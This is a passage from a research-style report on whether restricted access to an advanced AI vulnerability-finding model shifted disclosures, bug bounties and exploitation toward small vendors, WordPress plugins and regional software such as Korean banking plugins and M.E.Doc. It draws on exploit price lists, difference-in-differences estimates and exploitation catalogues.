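Legal risk can change exploit prices even when the software stays the same. Lis, Streatfeild and colleagues (2026) report in *US Sanctions Russian Zero‑Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* that the United States imposed sanctions on a Russia-based broker network in February 2026. A seller who has to worry about sanctions will probably charge more.

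The price lists may also be badly out of date. Crowdfense listed $500,000 for a WordPress exploit before Searchlight Cyber used $25 of computing to find a way to take over WordPress sites. If attackers can repeat searches like that one, few buyers will keep paying half a million dollars. But a lower price would let more attackers afford the exploit, so it would not make WordPress users safer.

### A Russian criminal market

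Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian-language forum, which the paper calls RuMarket, where ordinary criminals buy exploits. They do not buy from Crowdfense. Getting into the forum took about six months, because the administrators wanted proof that a newcomer was known on other hacking forums. Allodi examined trade from July 2010 to April 2017 and found 89 exploits for sale in 38 packages. The exploits targeted flaws that were already public, and buyers used them to infect large numbers of computers.

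All 89 were for software from three companies: Microsoft (43), Adobe (31) and Oracle (15, all for Java). Exploits sold on their own cost from about $150 to $8,000. Criminals could also rent an exploit kit (a ready-made server that attacks visitors' browsers), typically for a few hundred dollars.

Java was the market's most common target early on. In 2013 browsers began blocking plug-ins such as Java, and Oracle tightened Java's default settings. New Java exploits then almost disappeared from the market. If sellers had redirected their effort, exploits for other software should have become more common, but Microsoft and Adobe exploits continued at a steady rate and no fourth company appeared as a target. There is no sign of a large shift, though a modest one would be hard to see with only 15 Java exploits over seven years.

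Allodi identified exploits by their CVE numbers, which flaws in small products often lack. This method would miss some long-tail exploits, though probably not many. In a random sample of 50 posts about exploits, the adverts offered 35 identifiable exploits, 30 of which had a CVE number.

A likelier reason for the missing long tail is that criminals did not need it. Half of the new exploits for a company's software appeared about six months or more after the previous one. Allodi suggests that most flaws have no economic value to these attackers because another exploit often adds few victims. An attacker who can already infect millions of people through Adobe Flash has little reason to buy an exploit for an accounting package.

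Among exploits that were similarly severe and drew similar discussion on the forum, those in packages that cost twice as much had roughly half the odds of being used in mass attacks. This is a correlation, but it suggests that defenders who make exploits more expensive also make attacks rarer. AI could reverse that for obscure software if it lets criminals build an exploit for $25 that they once had to buy for $2,000.

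### Bug bounties in the year of AI

Vendors also buy flaws through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting them. These prices are public and current, so they are the best record of how AI has changed the market. Bounty prices used to rise. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in spring 2026 Google cut its basic reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500. Such a flaw lets an attacker read or overwrite data in the program's memory. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their old level. Google said AI had made long write-ups effortless, so it would now pay for concrete proof that a bug exists. But a full attack on Chrome still earned up to $250,000, and the highest reward for hacking Google's Pixel phones rose from $1 million to $1.5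 million. Google also shifted its Android rewards towards flaws that AI has more trouble finding.

According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google expected to pay more in total bug bounties in 2026, even with some individual rewards lower. The company said it was not trying to save money.

Google partly reversed the cuts in October. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that the basic reward quadrupled to $2,000, with up to $20,000 for flaws that give an attacker more control. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, describes the new focus as complex memory flaws. News of the largest Chrome bounty so far came out the same week. Google paid $250,000 to the security company XBOW, which had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days, according to Cubbins (2026),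 in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. In November Google added a $250,000 reward for design flaws that give an outsider full administrative control in its cloud, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*.

By contrast, two bounty programmes for open-source software stopped taking reports. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the open-source products it publishes, such as the programming language Go. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already complained about hallucinated bugs in March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). It still pays for security improvements to these projects and promises an update on the programme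 in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in open-source software that much of the internet relies on, stopped taking reports in the spring.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, also received a flood of AI-generated reports. It then kept its bug bounty open but split it into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

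Even genuine findings may now earn less than the posted reward, because bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and people who run similar models on the same code will often find the same flaws. A $2,000 reward with a one-in-four chance of being first is worth $500 on average. Mosk found that independent researchers turned to other vendors' code after Project Glasswing began, and lower expected rewards may be part of the reason.

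### Would displacement show up in prices?

If better protection sent buyers from browsers to other software, browser exploits should become more expensive because they are scarcer, and exploits for the other software should too because more people want them. Steady prices elsewhere would be only weak evidence against displacement, because sellers with AI may find enough new flaws to meet the extra demand at the old price. To distinguish that from no displacement, one would need to know how many exploits brokers sell as well as what they charge, and brokers don't disclose that.

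The top offer for a desktop Chrome exploit tripled between Zerodium's last price list and Crowdfense's, while the top offer for an exploit of a web server such as Apache stayed at $500,000. The two companies have different customers, though. Both lists also predate Project Glasswing, so they can provide some evidence about browser hardening but none about restricted AI.

Only the bounties cover the months since April, and they do not show a simple rise in the cost of attacking protected software. Google first cut its bounties for ordinary Chrome flaws sharply, which suggests that AI was finding these flaws faster than defenders were eliminating them. The increase in October might mean that such flaws were getting scarcer, or just that Google had cut too far and lost good researchers. Vendors set bounties partly to control how many reports they have to read, so bounties are a poor guide to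 what an attacker would pay.

Long-tail software often has no exploit price to track. Wordfence runs a bounty for WordPress plugins, but it pays nothing for flaws in plugins that are closed to downloads or sales. Those plugins can stay installed on websites, where a criminal who finds a flaw can still exploit it.

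## What changed after Project Glasswing began?

Most of the exploit prices and older attack counts predate restricted AI, so they help little in judging it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, directly studied the months since Project Glasswing's launch. The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 listed only in China's national database. Mosk used them to estimate how early access affected the number of flaws the chosen firms disclosed, the outside researchers who search those firms' code, and attacks.

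### Two comparison groups

Comparing flaw counts before and after April would not separate the effect of Project Glasswing from everything else that happened that spring, including the release of better public models. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change at comparison firms from the change at Glasswing firms. This method assumes that flaw counts in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme, and that the programme did not affect the comparison firms. The second assumption fails if the programme diverted attackers to those firms.

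The Glasswing group has 13 members: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Their disclosure rates differed widely before the launch, when Microsoft disclosed about 100 vulnerabilities a month and CrowdStrike about one a year.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. They are an imperfect match for the Glasswing firms. Five of them account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities, and three of those five (Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link) are best known for routers. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and Glasswing firms' disclosures would have seemed to rise by comparison.

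Mosk looked for signs of such a change in the share of flaws published through independent channels. Stricter rules should have raised that share, because researchers abroad can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's cooperation. It fell from 63% to 61%.

The other comparison group consists of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. Some of them may have gained access when the programme expanded in June, so Mosk ended this comparison in May. But others may already have had access by then, because the programme admitted some unnamed organisations at its launch. In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic cites Cloudflare, one of the 26, as a partner that had found many bugs. If several of these firms already had the model, the comparison understates its effect.

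### A doubling of disclosures

The table adds up the monthly averages that Mosk gives for individual firms. A flaw that affects two firms counts twice.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | 343 | 675 | 1,899 |
| 267 Chinese firms | 169 | 204 | 187 |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 196 | 236 | 985 |

Microsoft and Google dominate the first row, so Mosk's main estimate gives each firm the same weight and compares proportional growth, using the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The estimate is 0.784 log points, which means Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate (*e*^0.784 ≈ 2.19). The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 a month, so this is about 36 more a month. The 95% confidence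 interval is wide, from roughly 45% to 230%.

When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the method showed no effect, as it should. The result also doesn't depend on one firm, since the increase is still about 100% without Google.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which AI is particularly good at finding because a crash confirms them.

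The firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of flaws that they had known about for months. A vendor typically reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, so a backlog would produce long waits between reservation and publication. At Glasswing firms, the median wait fell from 75 days to 22.

Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase is 0.339 log points, or about 40%, and the confidence interval includes zero. Much of the difference between 120% and 40% probably arises because this comparison ends in May, before the steepest part of the rise. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months than later. Extending the comparison would not help, because the 26 firms stopped being a plausible guide to what would have happened without Mythos. Oracle's monthly disclosures alone rose from 28 before the launch to 719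 after June.

### How much of this was Mythos?

In July, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) had reported a similar rise. For June, it counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. A later update (Epoch AI, 2026) put July's total at about 2,500, five times the pre-Mythos record, which Epoch had since revised upwards.

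These multiples are larger than Mosk's partly because Epoch AI had no comparison group, so they include any growth that would have happened anyway. The 21 organisations also include Oracle, Adobe, Samsung and others that were not launch partners.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to selecting some organisations and adding up their totals. The firm examined each of the 100 organisations that issue the most CVE records and found a measurable recent acceleration at only 24. The analysis probably dates from June, because it describes Mythos as "now banned". Disclosures have risen sharply since then. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 new CVE records in November, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025.

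The 13 Glasswing firms accounted for only about a fifth of the increase in disclosures between June and September, so most of the newly disclosed flaws are in other organisations' software. Some of the issuers whose output grew fastest in Empirical Security's analysis, such as Patchstack and Wordfence, specialise in WordPress plugins. The disclosures therefore show that an exposure gap clearly opened between Glasswing firms and Chinese firms, but it is much less clear that one opened between Glasswing firms and everyone else.

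Besides Mythos Preview, Glasswing firms could also use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, while Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%, and the February jump was estimated at 57%. Mythos Preview may still account for some of that 57%, because launch partners were already using it in March.

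In early 2026, Google also built its own system for searching Chrome's code with its Gemini models. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), the system found a way out of the browser's sandbox that had been in the code for more than 13 years.

Spending may also explain some of the rise. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a budget as large as Glasswing's credits. Its best example is curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly searched before. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. If spending also explains most of the findings in other software, the lack of credits hurt small vendors outside the programme more than the lack of access to the model.

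### Did repairs keep up?

Finding more flaws does little good if vendors can't keep up with the repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. Mosk used these dates and found that Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors at fixing flaws, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass software makers' fixes on to their own users, still took a median of one day to do so.

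Both measures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most were not yet public. Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 firms together made about 470 extra disclosures a month, of any severity. The figures cover different organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many flaws are still waiting to be fixed or disclosed. Anthropic believes that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limits progress more than finding them does, and it met the same problem when it scanned open-source projects.

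Some repairs never appear in the public record. Cloudflare told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare disclosed no vulnerabilities in April or May and about one a month from June to September. It probably disclosed so few because it runs most of its software itself, so its customers have nothing to install and need no CVE record. Disclosure counts therefore understate the benefit to companies that sell services, and probably understate their lead over small vendors whose customers install the software themselves.

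### Bug hunters moved to other code

Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but those who looked for flaws in Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with the firms using it. When a vendor finds its own flaws first, outsiders have fewer bounties to earn.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. He measured what share of each one's 2024 findings were in Glasswing firms' products, then tracked their credits from January 2025 to September 2026. Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of non-Chinese vendors outside the programme. They were no more likely to stop work altogether.

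This is diffusion of benefits, because protecting one set of products led professional bug hunters to examine other products, whose makers could then fix the flaws.

The benefit seems small, however. Before the launch, the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each averaged about one flaw every four years in other non-Chinese vendors' products. Multiplying that rate by two and a half for all 981 adds fewer than 30 reports a month, while the CVE list was growing by thousands. We also don't know how many of those reports went to small vendors, because the "other non-Chinese vendors" category includes Samsung and Siemens as well as website plugin developers.

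The specialists' move away from Glasswing code may also have begun before the project did. People chosen because they found many flaws in one year tend to find fewer later anyway. Mosk tried to avoid this problem by starting the comparison in 2025 instead of 2024. But the specialists' reports on Glasswing code were already falling gradually during 2025, and he accepts that part of the later fall may continue that trend.

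Changes to bounties are another possible cause. SecurityWeek described Google's cuts to Chrome rewards in the spring, and The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Apple limited how many bugs a researcher could submit. Either change could push researchers towards other vendors, even if Google's or Apple's own team had found nothing new.

Outsiders' reports of flaws in Glasswing code roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. The experienced specialists were competing with these newcomers as well as with the vendors' own teams. Microsoft's payments are consistent with this increased competition. It paid just over $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million to 344 the year before, so average earnings per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000.

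Researchers with years of experience in one vendor's code were finding flaws in other code within months, so attackers' unfamiliarity with small products may not protect those products for long. Attackers have less reason than researchers to move to other code, though, because a flaw that the vendor has already fixed earns no bounty but still works against customers who have not installed the update.

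### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

To see whether attackers used the additional flaws, Mosk combined the exploited-vulnerability catalogues of CISA and VulnCheck, which together cover 5,718 CVE records. Attackers have had far longer to exploit a flaw published in January 2024 than one published this summer, so he counted only exploitation that became known within a fixed period after publication, such as one or three months.

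Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the drop in the one-month share is not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds. In both comparisons, most of the decline came from zero-days. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" because it rests on only 13 firms with access.

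Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Their total disclosures rose from roughly 343 a month before April to roughly 675 a month in April and May, so the exploited share fell from 1.9% to 1.0%. The share fell because the firms had added hundreds of flaws that attackers were not using, which Mosk calls dilution.

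Dilution affects the zero-day share most. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone has detected an attack. Models can find flaws by reading code, without anyone detecting an attack, so publishing more of these flaws lowers the zero-day share even if attackers don't change their behavior.

Dilution alone would have halved the share, but the share fell by an estimated two thirds. The rest of the fall may be chance or a real drop in attacks, and the counts are too imprecise to tell which. The next table converts Mosk's estimates, which compare Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, into percentages. The "after" period includes only flaws published in April and May.

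| Change in number of exploited vulnerabilities | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Zero-days | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| N-days, within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. This is true for zero-days and for all exploitation within two or three months, but not for exploitation within one month or for n-days, which could have nearly tripled. The uncertainty about n-days is unfortunate because they are the attacks that a surge of published fixes would most likely cause. Each calculation uses only 14 to 18 firms, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

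If Glasswing firms were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It would take time, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. There are also only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

Attackers had more material to work with, because the number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code (a working demonstration that anyone can copy) rose by about two thirds. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws as just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the highest expected return. Displacement depends on the same kind of limit. A simpler explanation for some of the unused flaws is that browsers and phones often update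 automatically, so fewer victims may be left by the time an attacker has copied the demonstration.

### What displacement would do to the comparison

None of these results measures attacks that moved to other firms. Mosk asked whether exploitation at Glasswing firms changed relative to comparison firms, so any attacks that moved to the comparison firms would distort the answer.

Suppose Glasswing firms and comparison firms each suffered 50 attacks before the launch. The invented figures below show five possible outcomes.

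| What happened | Glasswing firms | Comparison firms | Difference-in-differences | Change in all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks prevented, none moved | 50 → 40 | 50 → 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Five of the ten moved | 50 → 40 | 50 → 55 | −15 | −5 |
| All ten moved | 50 → 40 | 50 → 60 | −20 | 0 |
| Comparison firms benefited too | 50 → 40 | 50 → 45 | −5 | −15 |
| Programme did nothing, but attackers' own AI helped against comparison firms | 50 → 50 | 50 → 60 | −10 | +10 |

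The programme appears most successful when all ten attacks simply moved to unprotected software and it prevented none, and least successful when it protected everyone. An estimate of −10 could mean either that the programme prevented ten attacks or that it had no effect while attacks elsewhere rose.

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that if a programme can affect the comparison group, difference-in-differences measures the effect on the treated group minus the effect on the comparison group. Researchers cannot separate the two effects without further assumptions. An estimate of zero could therefore mean that the programme affected both groups equally.

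The choice of comparison group can change a study's result. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) gives the example of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that encouraged businesses to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Researchers who compared the zones with rejected applicants, typically far away, found significant reductions in poverty. Others compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also helped their immediate neighbours.

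Mosk's findings on researchers show that Project Glasswing affected firms outside it. Bug hunters who moved to those firms' code added to the disclosures there, which would make the increase at Glasswing firms look slightly too small. Attackers who moved would make the fall in the share of flaws exploited look too large. The study does not estimate how much of that fall, if any, came from a rise elsewhere. Attacks on Chinese products also tend to come to light months later than attacks on Glasswing firms' products, so the catalogues may not yet show any attacks that moved there this summer.

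Exploited vulnerabilities at Glasswing firms have held steady at 6.5 a month. The rate should have fallen if many attackers had left for easier targets, a test that needs no comparison group. So far there is no sign that they did. But attackers also had better AI, and the rate might have risen without the programme. In that case, Project Glasswing would have prevented some attacks, and some of those could have moved to other targets. Attackers could also have stopped looking for new browser flaws in April and still be using exploits they had already built.

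To measure spillovers, Butts proposes sorting the untreated group by distance from the treated one and estimating the effect at each distance. For software, distance could mean how much products differ, so the nearest firms might be other makers of browsers and firewalls, and the furthest might be makers of unrelated products. If attackers were moving to unprotected software, exploitation should rise most among the nearest firms. Mosk's data currently include too few exploited vulnerabilities to test this. Over the period of the main comparison, attackers exploited 59 Glasswing vulnerabilities within three months of publication, but only eight in Chinese firms' products.

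The two comparison groups, one with only Chinese firms and the other with only large firms, leave out most of the small vendors that people worry about. If attackers had moved from Chrome to a Brazilian accounting program or an abandoned WordPress plugin, Mosk's estimates for Glasswing firms would be no less accurate, but they would not include the new victims.

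## Are attacks moving onto small vendors' and regional software?

Public catalogues of exploited flaws cover hundreds of vendors that Mosk's two comparison groups leave out. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded a sharp rise in attacks on website software, much of it made by small plugin developers. Displacement could explain this rise, but so could better reporting or attackers' use of AI. No published count separates small vendors from large ones.

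### Exploited flaws by type of product

Neither VulnCheck nor CISA publishes counts by product type that divide at April 2026, so the best available comparison is between half-years. *State of Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* breaks down the first half of 2026. The middle column below shows the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). It is approximate because VulnCheck may have reclassified some flaws between the two reports. Each flaw counts once, in the period when someone first reported an attack that used it.

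| Newly exploited flaws | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website systems and their plugins | 86 (20%) | 77 (17%) | 163 (33%) |
| Network edge devices | 77 (18%) | 114 (25%) | 68 (14%) |
| Server software | 61 (14%) | 43 (10%) | 40 (8%) |
| Open-source software | 55 (13%) | 74 (16%) | 40 or fewer |
| Operating systems | 38 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 44 (9%) |
| All products | 432 | 452 | 495 |

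The count for website systems more than doubled, while the count for everything else fell from 375 to 332. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) attributes much of the volume to WordPress plugins, though attackers also targeted Drupal, Ghost and Kentico Xperience. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned of a large campaign against such systems around the same time.

The number of exploited flaws in operating systems rose from 28 to 44, when it should have fallen if attackers had left the major platforms for plugins. The period also starts three months before Project Glasswing, and Garrity does not say how many of the 163 website flaws became known before April.

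In 2025 the non-profit Shadowserver was most often the first to report an attack, but in the first half of 2026 it was Patchstack, with 70 first reports. Wordfence had another 20. If all 90 concerned website software, these two WordPress specialists supplied more than half of that category. Garrity links an earlier rise that began in 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and a third firm assigning many more CVE numbers to plugin flaws. Some of the latest increase may likewise reflect closer attention to plugins.

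The fall for open-source software is partly due to how VulnCheck categorizes products. It counts AI products separately, though many of them are open-source projects, and the number of exploited flaws in that category rose from 14 in all of 2025 to 28 in half a year.

Network equipment's share of the flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue fell from 25% to 14%, but Cisco Talos (2026) reports that network equipment's share of known exploited flaws rose from 20% in the first quarter of 2026 to 24% by the middle of the year. Talos probably works from CISA's much shorter list, which contains few plugin flaws, so a surge in plugin attacks would barely lower network equipment's share there.

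CISA's catalogue allows a rough comparison for the months just after the launch. SecPod counts 75 additions between April and June 2026, against an average of 61 a quarter in 2025. Attackers were evidently still targeting two of Glasswing's launch partners, Microsoft and Cisco, which accounted for 15 and seven of the additions, or almost 30% together.

Recorded Future's data show a fall in Microsoft's share of exploited flaws, which would be consistent with displacement, but no sign that attacks on Microsoft declined. Its *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* attributes 17% of exploited flaws to Microsoft products. The company's later report, Recorded Future (2026), counts 215 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier. That implies about 160 in the first half of 2025, of which Microsoft's 17% was four or five a month. For August 2026, Recorded Future (2026)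 lists 73 flaws from 45 vendors, with Microsoft at about 11%, or eight flaws. One month is too little to establish a trend, and the company may have selected the August flaws differently.

None of these sources has a category for small vendors. "Website systems" includes both Drupal, which governments use, and plugins with a few dozen installations. "Network edge devices" covers Cisco as well as makers of cheap home routers, and "open-source software" covers corporate-funded projects as well as those with one volunteer. To see whether attacks had moved onto small vendors' and regional software, someone would need to sort the flaws exploited in the months before and after April by number of users or vendor size.

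### What the catalogues miss

Mosk has the most useful baseline for how often attacks on different vendors become known. It covers flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and follows them until late October 2026, using the VulnCheck and CISA catalogues together.

| | Glasswing firms | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Chinese firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 9,246 | 5,287 | 3,906 | 84,790 |
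| Share exploited | 2.39% | 1.42% | 1.61% | 1.49% |
| Number exploited | 221 | 75 | 63 | 1,265 |
| Of these, already exploited when published | 57% | 44% | 25% | 41% |
| Median wait between publication and the first report of an attack, in days | 0 | 6 | 175 | 17 |
| Share that CISA's catalogue includes | 72% | 52% | 6% | 16% |

Attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw in a Glasswing firm's product than a flaw elsewhere. But 78% of the exploited flaws were in the products of "all other firms", because these firms have so many flaws. Attacks on other firms' products were therefore already normal before anyone restricted access to a model. The group also includes some very large firms, so the 78% does not measure small vendors' share of attacks.

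CISA's catalogue alone would overstate the Glasswing firms' share of exploited flaws, putting it at almost 40% when it is 14% in the combined catalogues. Based on the shares in the last row, CISA listed about 159 of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws and about 245 from everyone else. CISA's list exists to protect US government networks, which have little use for products such as Tenda home routers.

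Suppose attackers moved to Chinese routers and cameras in the summer of 2026, and attacks on them came to light at the usual rate. Of every 100 newly exploited flaws that would eventually reach the catalogues, 38 would do so within 90 days of publication, and only about six would ever appear on CISA's list. For Glasswing firms, the figures are 76 and 72. A move from well-observed to poorly observed products would therefore look at first like an overall fall in attacks.

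The true delays are longer than the table shows, because Mosk can only count from the day a flaw became public. If attackers used a flaw in secret for six months before the vendor disclosed both the flaw and the attacks, the recorded delay is zero. The percentages also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which are presumably most common where few people are looking. Microsoft, Apple and Google employ teams that hunt for attacks on their own products and often announce them along with the fix, while a three-person company will usually learn of an attack only if a customer reports it.

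Like flaws in WordPress plugins, flaws in some Russian software stay out of the catalogues because they have no CVE number. Mosk names several Russian vendors, including Astra Linux and Postgres Professional, that publish their flaws in Russia's national database and had no CVE record between January 2024 and October 2026. The figures in the table would therefore be the same however many flaws in Astra Linux attackers had exploited.

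Catalogues of exploited flaws can show a jump even when the rate of attacks is steady. VulnCheck recorded 64 newly exploited flaws in May 2025, 165 in June and 89 in July. In June, according to Garrity, VulnCheck went through Shadowserver's records and assigned CVE numbers to more than 30 flaws that attackers were already using. It had also recently started taking reports from CrowdSec, which shares data on attacks. If the same spike had come a year later, two months after Glasswing began, many people would have taken it for displacement.

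VulnCheck now also runs canaries, which are real computers with vulnerable software that it puts online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against the canaries, only 12 of which CISA had listed.

A recent case shows that detecting attacks depends heavily on where the canaries are. OpenEMR is free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that more than 100 of its flaws received CVE records in November. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, set up OpenEMR canaries in seven countries, and the first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days, the canaries recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using eight flaws. None of the eight is on CISA's list.

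The attacks began after publication, so they look like a response to the disclosures and provide little evidence about whether the attackers had moved from better-protected software. Without the canaries, the attacks might not have been publicly recorded for months. A clinic whose patient files were stolen may not know about the theft or which flaw the thieves used.

Catalogues of flaws also omit attacks that don't need a flaw in the product. In late August 2026, a hacker took over part of the internet routing of the company behind Virtualizor, a tool for managing web servers, and sent its users malicious updates. *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the attack lasted almost 33 hours. *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (Google Cloud, 2026) describes attackers who changed settings on the update servers of AOMEI, another software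 company, for short periods to install a trojan. If better code at large vendors pushes attackers towards small vendors' update servers, the number of exploited flaws might not change anywhere.

### Regional software was already a target

Regional software has attracted serious attackers for at least a decade. The best-known case involved M.E.Doc, a program that most Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. On 27 June 2017, attackers used its update system to deliver NotPetya, malware that made computers permanently unusable. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Multinationals bore much of the loss, including the shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on its network because it did business in Ukraine.

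The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian military intelligence officers, wanted to harm Ukraine. A tax program that nearly every Ukrainian company had to run was an ideal way in, regardless of how secure other software was. They also had ways to attack a major platform, since NotPetya spread between computers partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March.

A better way of finding flaws would probably not have saved M.E.Doc either. Cisco's researchers found in *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) that the attackers had stolen an administrator's password and used it to reconfigure the update server. A model that searched the tax program's code would not have discovered this. A model that reviewed the company's servers and passwords might have helped, but most access programmes don't offer that service.

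South Korea has a more widespread problem. Online banking customers there usually have to install several security programs, for example to stop other software from recording what they type. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (USENIX Security, 2025), Yun, Jeong and colleagues examined seven of these programs and found 19 vulnerabilities, some of which would let a malicious website record keystrokes or run code on the visitor's computer. Of 400 people surveyed, 97.4% had installed such software. The 48 computers the researchers inspected averaged nine of these programs each, many of them years out of date.

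These programs weaken the sandbox that browser makers spent years building, because they run outside it, often with extensive rights over the computer, and accept requests from web pages. An attacker who finds it too difficult to escape Chrome's sandbox could look for a flaw in one of these programs instead. For attacks on Korean users, such flaws are among the closest substitutes for a browser exploit, so displacement from browsers should show up there early.

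Attackers were already exploiting regional software before the access programmes existed. Kaspersky's *Operation SyncHole* (2025) describes a campaign by Lazarus, a North Korean state group, against at least six South Korean organisations from November 2024. The group infected Korean news sites that its targets were likely to visit. Kaspersky believes the group then exploited Cross EX, which lets banking security programs work with different browsers, although the exact method is unclear. Once inside, the group used a flaw in Innorix Agent, a Korean file-transfer program, to reach other computers. Kaspersky also found another flaw in Innorix Agent and reported it before anyone was known to have used it.

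In Japan, attackers exploited a critical flaw in LANSCOPE Endpoint Manager, which companies use to manage their employees' computers. Its maker, Motex, disclosed the flaw on 20 October 2025. Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reported that customers had been receiving suspicious traffic aimed at it since April. The security company Sophos attributed a campaign that exploited the flaw to Bronze Butler, a Chinese state-backed group that had exploited a similar Japanese product, SKYSEA Client View, in 2016.

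CISA added the LANSCOPE flaw to its catalogue within two days of disclosure, so regional products do sometimes appear there quickly. But attackers had probably been exploiting it for six months by then. A case like this would have a delay of zero in Mosk's table.

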